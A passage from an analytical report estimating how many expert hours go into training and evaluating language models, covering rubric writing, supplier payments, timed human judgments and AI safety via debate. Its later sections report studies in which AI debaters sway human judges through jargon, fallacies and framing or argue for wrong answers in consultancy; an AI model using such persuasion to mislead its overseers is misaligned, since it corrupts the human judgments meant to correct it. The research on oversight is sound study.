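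The evidence against relying on models to write rubrics comes mainly from companies that sell human data. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI, had a language model add detail to human-written criteria. Agreement between automated and human graders, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The experiment tested the rewriting of good rubrics, so it doesn't show how well a model could write them from scratch. Mehta and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which model-written rubrics were about 27 percentage points less accurate than human ones.

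Foody argues that a model cannot reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. He makes exceptions for some coding tasks and for training a weaker model on a stronger one's tasks. If he is right, human authors are needed most for the most capable model, because no stronger model exists to write its rubrics.

### One task, many attempts

Writing a task takes far longer than judging one output, but the task can then score any number of outputs. If an expert spends W hours on a task, including review, and the model makes n attempts at it in each of r training runs, then

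expert seconds per attempt = 3,600 × W / (n × r).

A task that takes an expert 10 hours to write requires 36 seconds of expert time per attempt if it is used for 1,000 attempts, or six minutes if it is used for only 100.

The number of attempts is often below 1,000. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per run and five uses of each task, or 320 attempts in total. At 10 hours a task, that is just under two minutes per attempt. Foody mentions about 100 attempts in a run, which gives the six minutes above. Surge AI used 16 attempts per task in one pass through CoreCraft, a simulated company where models handle customer support. If a 10-hour task were used only in that pass, it would take 37.5 minutes per attempt.

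OpenAI's 2020 summarization project needed between 1.9 and 9.3 minutes of labeler time per comparison. A reused expert-written task can take about as much human time per scored output, or less, while covering work that takes a professional hours. However, lawyers or engineers write these tasks, while the early labelers were mostly hourly workers without special qualifications.

A model also learns less from repeated attempts at one task than from attempts at new tasks. In the *Autorubric* experiment, the average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. The number of perfect scores among 81 validation answers rose from 21 to 30. This was one short run with about 320 training prompts, but it shows that expert time per attempt can keep falling after more attempts have stopped helping.

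### When a task becomes too easy

A task stops being useful when the model solves it every time. Many developers use training methods that compare a group of attempts at the same task and favour whatever the better attempts did. When all the attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a pass and a failure is

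1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing a mixed group, meaning at least one success and one failure. That chance is 47% at a pass rate of 99% and 6% at 99.9%.

Developers retire tasks well before that point. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might discard a task at around 70%. At that rate, nearly every group of 64 attempts still includes both successes and failures, so developers probably discard the task because harder ones make better use of computing time. Tasks at 0% can be worth keeping, because the model may begin to solve them after training on easier ones.

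Rubrics with partial credit can measure improvement on tasks that a model still fails, such as when it goes from meeting 15 of 30 criteria to meeting 28. They help less once the model meets nearly all the criteria. If a task has 20 independent criteria and the model meets each one 98% of the time, it meets all 20 only 67% of the time. Its score on individual criteria then has almost no room to improve, even though it still fails the task 33% of the time.

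A task can pass through this range quickly. Mehta and colleagues report results from June 2026 on the public ComplexConstraints evaluation, in which GPT-5.4 met every criterion on 4.9% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 38.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 33.6% and 34.9%, so a new version does not always score much higher. On GDPval, the best model in the original test matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, later put GPT-5.2 at around 71%.

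These averages do not show how long a task stays useful, because a model that averages 40% may solve some tasks every time and others never. They also come from evaluations, and training on a task should shorten its useful life, though a single run may not exhaust it. After Mercor trained an open model on its 1,800 tasks, the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, still far below 70%. A task that is too easy for the leading model can still be used to train weaker ones, and Mercor sells some of its datasets to several customers.

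Stronger models increase the expert hours a frontier developer needs, because old tasks stop being useful and their replacements are harder to write. If a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be impossible, and one founder told Barber and Denain that a second person then has to solve it without seeing the answer. That adds seven hours for a task of GDPval's average length. Foody expects developers to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

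A developer that keeps 10,000 tasks in use, each taking 10 hours to write and lasting two years, needs 50,000 expert hours a year to replace them. If the tasks last six months and take 20 hours to write, it needs 400,000.

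## Hours inferred from spending on data work

AI developers now publish few label counts, but the companies that supply them with human data often advertise how much they pay their workers. Dividing payments by average pay gives hours:

hours = payments to workers / average hourly pay.

For a supplier that reports only its revenue, the margin has to come off first:

hours = revenue × (1 − margin) / average hourly pay.

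At $95 an hour, for example, $1 million buys about 10,500 paid hours. These include any training and review the supplier pays for, but not unpaid work, such as the tests some applicants complain about.

### Mercor's hours, step by step

Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) report in *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day*, a post on Mercor's blog, that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. They also give a weekly figure of over $14 million, so the daily rate applies seven days a week and comes to about $730 million a year.

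The average pay is less certain. The table uses a central value of $95 an hour, the average in a Financial Times profile summarised in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor*, which gives the same daily payments and number of workers. The low estimate of hours uses $125, the average that Mercor's chief executive, Foody, gave later in 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI. The high estimate uses $50, the bottom of the pay range in Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*.

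| Estimate | Average pay | Hours a week | Weekly hours per active contractor | Hours a year | Full-time workers at 1,700 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $125 | 112,000 | 3.7 | 5.8 million | 3,400 |
| Central | $95 | 147,000 | 4.9 | 7.7 million | 4,500 |
| High | $50 | 280,000 | 9.3 | 14.6 million | 8,600 |

Even the low estimate puts one week at Mercor at more than ten times the labeler hours of OpenAI's whole 2020 summarization project.

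Mercor's revenue is consistent with what the company says it pays contractors. The Information, a technology news site, saw documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the contractors' share of gross revenue at 60–70%. That comes to $368–430 million over six months, or $2.0–2.4 million a day. However, Sacra also cites the $2 million figure and may have used it to work out the percentage.

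Foody's claim of 2.5 million expert hours in one quarter is harder to check. It is about 30% above the central estimate of 1.9 million, and at $95 an hour it would require payments of $2.6 million a day. Mercor did pay that much later in the year, as its website listed daily payouts of over $4 million by late 2026. If the claim refers to the spring, average pay would have to be about $73 an hour.

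Average pay per hour worked may well be lower than the advertised rate. Mercor's website lists $90 as its "average contracted rate", which could be an average over contracts rather than over hours worked. Suppose a doctor contracted at $150 an hour works 5 hours and a generalist contracted at $50 an hour works 20. Their average contracted rate is $100, but they earn an average of $70 per hour worked. Dividing their combined earnings of $1,750 by $100 would give 17.5 hours instead of the 25 they worked.

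The hours per contractor suggest the same thing, because the generalist job is for 10–20 hours a week and the central estimate implies only 4.9. Either many active contractors work very little or lower-paid people work most of the hours. If all 30,000 contractors worked ten hours a week, the average pay would be about $47 an hour.

Dividing total payouts by an hourly rate instead overstates the hours if the payouts include bonuses or referral rewards. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe bonuses paid to contractors for completing tasks, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports a $250 reward for referring a new worker.

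At $90 an hour, the later payouts of $4 million a day would buy about 16 million hours a year.

### Other suppliers

Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, publishes figures close to Mercor's. In a 2026 job advertisement, Handshake said it paid about $60 million a month to over 30,000 people and had an annual revenue rate of about $1 billion. Payments to workers would then be 72% of revenue, slightly above the 60–70% that Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* estimates for companies of this kind.

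According to Sacra, Handshake pays its experts $100–125 an hour for specialised work in mathematics, physics and computer science. If all the work paid that much, Handshake would be buying 480,000 to 600,000 hours a month, or 16 to 20 hours per person. The total would be higher if some of the work paid less.

The estimate for Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has to start from revenue. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. If 65% went to workers, they received $910 million. That figure could be too high, because Surge grew without outside investors and has been profitable from the start, so its margin may be larger than Mercor's.

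Surge's average pay is an even larger source of uncertainty. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Rate Card* found a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge for law, medicine and finance in late 2026. But estimates of the company's workforce range from about 50,000 expert contractors in Sacra's *Surge AI* to the hundreds of thousands of gig workers that Dagens PS mentions, and most of these workers probably earn far less. The $910 million bought about 9 million hours if average pay is $100 an hour, or about 29 million if it is $31, the average that Mercor compiled for AI trainers generally.

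| Supplier | Payments to workers, yearly rate | Average pay assumed | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, May 2026 | $730 million | $50–125 | 5.8–14.6 million |
| Mercor, late 2026 | $1.46 billion | $90 | 16 million |
| Handshake, 2026 | $720 million | $100–125 | 5.8–7.2 million |
| Surge AI, 2025 | $910 million, estimated from revenue | $31–100 | 9–29 million |

A rough upper limit on hours in the United States comes from *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics for the data supplier Scale AI. It estimates that the industry directly added $2.1 billion to US output in 2024 and provided paid work for about 200,000 people. The $2.1 billion includes profits and taxes as well as pay, so workers earned at most $10,500 each on average. At $31 an hour, that is at most 340 hours per person and 68 million hours in total. The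 industry also labels images for self-driving cars and medical scanners, so language models account for only part of this work.

### The laboratories' budgets

Most reports of what laboratories spend are second-hand. The news site ForkLog, summarising reporting by The Information, wrote that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain cite another report from The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025.

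A $1 billion budget would buy 6.8 million hours if it all went to suppliers like Mercor and 65% of it reached workers, at $95 an hour. The true number is probably lower, because part of an environment budget pays for building and running copies of office software. If half the money went to software, the budget would buy 3.4 million hours. The first calculation gives 55 million hours for OpenAI's $8 billion in 2030, or about half that if pay doubles by then.

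By contrast, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in one year and less after that. The forecasts may cover different things, since "training data" could mean licences for existing text.

### What the paid hours contain

Like Foody's quarterly total, the payments cover many customers and mix training with evaluation. Makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information. Mercor named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. At the central estimate, the 91% share corresponds to about 7 million hours a year, which is an upper limit for any single customer but not a useful estimate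 of that customer's hours.

Developers also spread their purchases across suppliers. The Information reported that Anthropic had tried many suppliers and that its individual researchers often made their own contracts with data companies, whereas OpenAI had a central team. One supplier's figures could therefore leave out most of what a laboratory buys.

A paid hour can also include both writing a task and judging an output, so dividing the total hours by the time a comparison takes would not give the number of comparisons. Mercor's generalist job involves writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Dagens PS describes experts who write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that the model gets wrong, and then correct the answers.

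The word "expert" is also used loosely. Mercor's advertisement for generalists applies it to everyone on the project, including students who have not finished a master's degree. Mint interviewed a Mercor contractor with a background in video editing who captions clips and rates generated videos, a job advertised at up to $45 an hour. Her hours may count as expert hours for video, but not for medicine or mathematics.

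Average pay gives a rough estimate of the share of hours worked by specialists. If generalists earn $55 an hour and specialists $150, an average of $95 means that specialists work 42% of the hours, or 3.2 million of the central estimate's 7.7 million a year. But specialist pay differs between professions, and if it is only $110 an hour, the specialist share rises to 73%.

Even highly paid experts may have nothing left to teach the best models. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years. The latest version of ChatGPT then answers them within half an hour.

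### Whether pay and qualifications have risen

The evidence for a shift towards specialists is fairly strong. In 2022, OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors without regard to subject knowledge. By 2025, the hiring company HireArt had found in a pay survey that experts were displacing generalists, according to a summary in Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*. LIRNEasia, an Asian think tank, describes the same change in *The shift in AI data work from gig platforms to professional expertise* (2025), and an executive told Fast Company Middle East that the pools of workers had "way more PhDs".

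Workers at two data suppliers appear to have similar levels of education. In *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025), Labelbox says that 33% of its workers held master's degrees and 11% held doctorates. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 American workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform in October 2025 and found that 41% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, compared with 17% of the US workforce. Each source covers only one point in time, so neither can show a rise. Workers with degrees also don't necessarily work on tasks in their subject.

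It is less clear that pay for the same work has risen. Sacra cites earlier disclosures of over $85 an hour at Mercor, and the Financial Times reported $95. Dagens PS found $111 on Mercor's page for experts in 2026, but the company's main website later showed $90. The figures may average different groups, so they do not establish a trend.

Labelbox reported average pay of $50–75 in July 2025 and predicted that its best-paid trainers would earn $150–250 within 18 months. Across the market, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) found a median advertised rate of only $50 in December 2026. This median is a poor guide to average pay because it gives an advertisement for five people the same weight as one for five hundred.

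Spending can rise quickly without any increase in total hours. HireArt's survey put generalists in the United States at $12.50–15.50 an hour and highly skilled experts at over $100. A developer that pays generalists $14 an hour for 1,000 hours of work spends $14,000. If experts do 300 of those hours at $100 an hour instead, spending rises to $39,800 and expert hours rise from zero to 300, while total hours stay at 1,000.

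### More buyers or more hours per task

Mercor was paying workers over $1.5 million a day in October 2025, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. The later figure of over $4 million a day is about 2.7 times as high, after roughly a year. The Information reported that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year.

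This growth does not by itself show that better models need more human work for the same kinds of tasks. Mercor has gained newer laboratories as customers, and some of Handshake's growth may have come from work that developers would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Established developers are also buying data for more professions. If a developer adds law to medicine, its total hours can double while the hours needed for medicine stay the same. Handshake expects spending on training data to increase three to five times over the next few years, and to keep growing as developers extend models to new domains.

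Scarcity could also explain some of the spending. Foody says that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply, although he has an interest in describing demand as strong. If he is right, developers may be paying more than they did a year earlier for equally qualified specialists, and they would want more hours than they can buy.

Tracking one kind of task as models improve would give better evidence. An expert who wrote linguistics tasks for OpenAI told The Information that he could come up with three or four tasks a week that o3, a reasoning model, failed. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, he managed one or two. If he worked the same hours each week, each of these tasks took him 1.5 to 4 times as long to produce with GPT-5 as with o3.

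An increase in the number of buyers cannot explain that slowdown. But the evidence for it is one person's recollection, and he may have used his easiest ideas on o3, in which case some of the slowdown would have happened without a better model.

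## Timed measurements of single judgments

A few research teams have timed people making single judgments, mostly while testing models or building evaluations. These measurements are stronger evidence of how long the work takes than one person's recollection. The people timed read, compared and checked model outputs, as they would to produce training data, so the times give a reasonable idea of t in the hours formula.

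### From seconds to an hour

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) timed 74 computer science students who compared answers from models trained to be better at Estonian. Each student judged 24 pairs, and the median student took 2 hours 24 minutes, or 6 minutes a pair.

Each pair consisted of two complete conversations, each with two user requests. The requests involved planning, writing to a set format, mathematics or logic. Students read both conversations and marked which was better on fluency, grammar, following instructions across turns, and either usefulness or correctness. They then gave an overall preference. A developer who wanted only the overall preference might get it faster, although students would still have to read both conversations.

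Six minutes is within the range of 1.9 to 9.3 minutes per comparison estimated for OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, and close to the 5 minutes 39 seconds on the timer in the InstructGPT screenshot. This somewhat supports the rough totals for the early chatbots.

Simple labels take much less time. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to mark what German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. Three people labeled each of 1,000 sentences in each of two versions of the task, making 6,000 judgments. The total cost was about £828 including platform fees, so the work took at most 92 hours, or 55 seconds per judgment.

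An expert on the same project reviewed existing labels for 1,000 sentences in "several hours". If that means three to eight hours, each sentence took 11 to 29 seconds.

Judging a single sentence can take much longer if the judge has to look something up. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team asked online workers to check facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot. In the first round, workers completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In later rounds, the rate fell to 13.0 to 14.8 an hour, or one every 4.1 to 4.6 minutes.

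Judgments of code took the longest. *ORCA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on translating data-science programs from one software library to another. People with 5 to 10 years' experience wrote reference translations, and a second person checked each one. A check took about 15 minutes for a short piece of code and about an hour for a whole project.

| Judgment | Source | Time per judgment | Where the figure comes from |
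|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing existing labels on a sentence | Donhauser and colleagues | 11–29 seconds | "Several hours" taken as 3–8 |
| Labeling opinions in a sentence | Donhauser and colleagues | At most 55 seconds | Total cost and hourly pay |
| Checking the facts in a sentence | Jain and colleagues | 2.4–4.6 minutes | Ratings per paid hour |
| Comparing two conversations | Dorkin and colleagues | 6 minutes | Recorded median |
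| Checking a short code translation | Li and colleagues | 15 minutes | Approximate average |
| Checking a translated project | Li and colleagues | 1 hour | Approximate average |

Checking a translated project takes about 900 times as long as choosing between two video clips did in the 2017 experiments.

### Whether checking is cheaper than doing

Training on judgments instead of demonstrations saves time only if people can check work faster than do it. The ratio of checking time to production time measures the saving.

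Li and colleagues, unusually, report both writing and checking times for the same tasks. A short translation took about 20 minutes to write and 15 to check, a checking-to-writing ratio of 0.75. A project took about 90 minutes to write and 60 to check, a ratio of 0.67. At these averages, 1,600 short tasks at 35 minutes each and 200 projects at 2.5 hours each would take about 1,430 hours, close to the roughly 1,400 the team reported.

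The ratio therefore fell slightly as the tasks grew. But the times are round figures, and the ratio would not have fallen if the longer check had taken 67.5 minutes instead of 60.

A small fall in the ratio of checking time to production time also does little to limit the hours. Production time rose 4.5-fold between short pieces and projects, so the ratio would have had to fall from 0.75 to 0.17 to keep each check at 15 minutes.

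At a ratio of 0.67, checking a seven-hour task, the average length in GDPval, would take 4 hours 40 minutes. Checking a 100-hour task, the kind that Mercor's chief executive expects developers to need, would take 67 hours. Two averages from a single coding project can't establish the ratio for legal or financial documents. But the ratio would have to be very low for long tasks to be quick to check, since even at 0.1, a 100-hour task would need ten hours of checking.

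The ORCA checks were unusually thorough. The checker planted errors in the code to see whether the automatic tests caught them, then ran correct alternative programs to make sure the tests accepted them, and wrote new tests for unusual inputs. Someone who only had to say which of two programs looked better would finish much sooner and miss more mistakes.

The checkers also seem to have worked differently on the large tasks. Projects averaged 744 lines of code, 22 times as many as the short pieces' 34, but took only four times as long to check. That is about 5 seconds a line for projects and 27 seconds for short pieces. The checkers probably ran tests on the larger programs instead of reading every line. Before settling their differences, the two checkers agreed 89.7% of the time on projects and 93.2% on short pieces. The faster checking may have missed slightly more, or larger programs may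 have offered more to disagree about.

The ratio of review time to labeling time appears lower for the sentiment labels, which were much smaller tasks. The expert spent 11 to 29 seconds per review, or 0.2 to 0.5 of the 55 seconds a crowdworker might have spent labeling. The ratio would be higher if the crowdworkers were faster. However, the expert had helped prepare the original labels and needed to change or remove only about 7% of them. A crowdworker reviewing unfamiliar labels would probably have been slower.

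Checking facts can take longer than writing them down. Workers took 2.4 to 4.6 minutes to check each sentence that Jain and colleagues used. A model wrote the sentences, so nobody timed a human writing them, but a person typing 40 words a minute would need half a minute for a 20-word sentence. At that speed, checking takes roughly 5 to 9 times as long as writing. The ratio would be lower for a careful writer, who would also research the sentence. But a writer can produce a plausible sentence without research, while the judge has to do the research to find out whether it is true.

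These ratios range from about 0.2 to 9, and the size of the task does not explain the range. People checked quickly when they had something to check against, such as existing labels or automatic tests. When they had to find the evidence themselves, checking took longer than typing the claim. In the only direct comparison between small and large tasks of the same kind, the ratio barely fell, so checking time rose almost in proportion to the work.

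### Judges who read debates

Debate is meant to supply the judge with the evidence, so that the judge does not have to do the research.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. After each round, the judge commented, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

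For comparison, the judge sometimes questioned a single expert, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for. The researchers call this consultancy and treat it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for an answer to a person who can't tell whether it is right. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also 32% shorter.

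The sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which take about 4 minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, or about 5,000 words, and would take about 21 minutes. Four minutes is a lower limit on the judge's time per session, because judges also had to think and write comments. The true saving was therefore smaller than these reading times suggest.

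Judges gave up some accuracy for the saving. The researchers had chosen questions that everyone with unlimited access to the story had answered correctly, so relying on the debate lowered judges' accuracy by up to 16 percentage points.

Some of the loss came from judges stopping too early. The scoring rule deducted 0.05 points for each extra round, so another round was worthwhile if it would raise the judge's confidence in the right answer from 80% to about 83%. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. More time per judgment might have prevented some of these errors.

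The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 played the experts. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving. Each debate between humans also took the time of two people who had read the story, and AI debaters would eliminate those hours.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in about two and a half minutes.

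Debate raised single judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not change it significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Judges did much worse in these debates than in the New York ones. The judges here had no verified quotations from a hidden text to rely on, and the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater could win by style. In the study, 369 people read a six-turn AI debate about a detective story and then named the culprit. Some debates were plain, and in others one side used more jargon, longer arguments, logical fallacies or a strong early framing of the evidence.

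Participants were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose a side when it used one of these techniques (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random sample of debates using these techniques would probably show a smaller effect.

The study planned and paid for 15 minutes per participant, including instructions, a practice round and a questionnaire, so the verdict itself should have taken less. It discarded 31 of 400 submissions because the participants failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. Discarding them adds about 8% to the time per usable verdict.

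These experiments measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict, while the theorems about debate concern how much a judge has to inspect. A judge has little to inspect in a debate of a few hundred words, but a verdict that is right 58% of the time is a much weaker training signal than one that is right 84% of the time.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues compared debate with simpler forms of help. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average worker.

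Workers still did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

In the next round, separate groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of the AI's output. Workers without help were right 67.3% of the time on the hard sentences, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only search results and selected quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped workers when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it produced no significant overall gain.

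Debate did not help either. Workers who saw two AI fact-checks arguing opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, not significantly different from the accuracy of workers alone. The debaters had no training in arguing both sides, and workers may have ignored the text because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

The quotations improved accuracy, but it is unclear whether they saved time. The 14.2 ratings an hour in that round is an average over nine assisted groups and one unassisted group. Workers in the next test all had quotations and made 14.8 ratings an hour, well below the 25.2 in the first, unassisted round. But they were judging harder sentences, so the quotations may not be why they were slower.

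The larger saving came from giving people fewer sentences to rate. In the first round, sentences averaged 5.5 usable ratings each. At 2.4 minutes per rating, rating all 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Rating only the 280 hard sentences, with quotations and at 4.1 minutes per rating, takes about 105 hours for the same number of ratings per sentence. Combining these ratings with AI verdicts on the other sentences gave the right answer 91.3% of the time.

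This saving depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the threshold may work less well on new ones. The people who judged the hard sentences included workers who had practiced in earlier rounds.

Practice made assistance less useful. By the last round, workers without assistance were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. The quotations no longer produced a significant gain on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate.

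### How errors raise the count

Accuracy affects the hours because a developer can correct an unreliable judgment by asking more people. Suppose n people judge the same item, n is odd, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right. With three judges who are each right 75% of the time, the formula gives 84%. Five judges give 89.6% and seven give 92.9%, so reaching 90% takes seven. If each judge is right only 60% of the time, it takes 41.

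| Accuracy of each judge | Judges needed for a 90% majority | Total time at 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 3 | 18 minutes |
| 75% | 7 | 42 minutes |
| 70% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 60% | 41 | 4.1 hours |
| 55% | About 163 | 16.3 hours |

The number rises steeply as accuracy approaches 50%. For larger panels it is roughly

n ≈ 1.64 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)².

Halving a judge's margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of judges needed for a majority vote to reach a given accuracy. Single judges reached 57.6% accuracy after a debate with Claude Opus 4.5, and at that rate a majority vote would need about 70 judges to be right 90% of the time. Even if each judge needed only two and a half minutes to read the debate, that would be nearly three person-hours per question.

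When each judge is right less than 50% of the time, adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate. Before the debate, 41.3% of those judges were right, and a majority of seven such judges would be right only 32% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows when a slower but more accurate judge can save time overall. In the fact-checking experiments, unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, while the time per rating rose from 2.4 to about 4.6 minutes. To reach 90% accuracy, seven judges at 75.1% would need about 17 minutes in total, while three at 82.7% would need about 14. The comparison is rough because the 4.6-minute average includes assisted workers. A specialist who is right 90% of the time without help could spend up to 42 minutes on an item without using more time than seven judges who take 6 minutes each.

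### Errors that judges share

Real panels are less accurate than the formula predicts. Individual fact-checkers were right 75.1% of the time, so a majority of five independent judges should have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, a gain about a third as large as expected.

The formula assumes that every item is equally hard, so that a judge's mistakes fall at random. In practice, some items mislead almost everyone. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 15% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is

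0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

A majority vote of seven judges gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of 80%. Forty-one judges would also get 80%, and no number drawn from this group would reach 90%, because adding judges only makes the majority more likely to choose the same wrong answers on the misleading items.

A persuasive debater can create such items on purpose. Suppose judges would normally be right 75% of the time, and one of the rhetorical techniques that Liu and colleagues tested lowered this by 8.6 percentage points. The number of judges needed for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time would then rise from 7 to about 15. If judges started at 60%, it would rise from 41 to about 2,100. If they started at 55%, their accuracy would fall below half, and adding judges would make the majority more likely to be wrong. Only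 one side used a technique in the experiment, so the effect might be smaller if both debaters did.

Discussion among judges can spread an error that one of them would otherwise have made alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which covers both human and AI judges, reports that when panels of similar judges conferred before deciding, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

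Unclear instructions can make several people fail in the same way. Two of the students in the German sentiment study marked every aspect that a sentence did not mention as "neutral", when they should have left it blank. Donhauser and colleagues had three students label each sentence and used the majority vote, so if both of these students had labeled the same sentence, their mistake would have become the final label. The researchers later added a warning to the instructions for the crowdworkers, which takes far less time than collecting extra votes.

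Agreement is therefore a poor sign that the answers are correct. In the harder version of that labeling task, five runs of a language model scored 90 out of 100 for agreement with each other, compared with 72 for two experts and 50 for students. But when the researchers trained another model on each set of labels, it scored 66 with the language model's, 69 with the students' and 71 with the expert's.

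Errors that judges share do more damage in training than independent ones. A reward model learns from many comparisons, so it can average out independent mistakes across different items. This is one reason a developer may prefer to label more comparisons once each. But if most judges favour confident jargon, the reward model learns to favour it too, and more labels from the same judges would teach it that preference more precisely. To correct it, the developer would need judges who do not share the preference, or evidence that lets the existing judges see the mistake.

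## Theorems on how many judgments a debate needs

Theorems about debate concern how N, the number of judgments, grows with the size of the work under review. Theorists prove them by treating the debaters, and usually the judge, as computer programs and working out the least the judge can look at and still reach the right verdict.

### One path through a large argument

The 2018 debate proposal already gave a reason to expect short debates. Irving and colleagues imagine two models, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

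The full case for the best destination would be an enormous tree containing every point about weather, beaches and cost, with every possible reply. The debate follows one branch, with each debater picking its strongest reply. A debater who switches to a new argument loses. If both debaters play well, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two professional Go players helps an amateur guess which is better.

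Long calculations also reduce to one branch. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). She also states how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that one number is prime instead of checking a million. Doubling the range adds one round.

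Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. For debate to work in practice, lying must be harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers regard whether it is as a question for experiments.

If training takes a million debates, one verdict per debate still means a million human verdicts, so Irving and colleagues wanted a trained predictor to judge most of the debates. They expected this predictor to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The theorem does not give the number of human verdicts the predictor would need.

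### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves results for debates in which the debaters have realistic computing power and the tasks depend on human judgment. It represents human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. A task is a long procedure that sometimes consults the oracle. One example is a legal contract in which a person might have to judge every passage.

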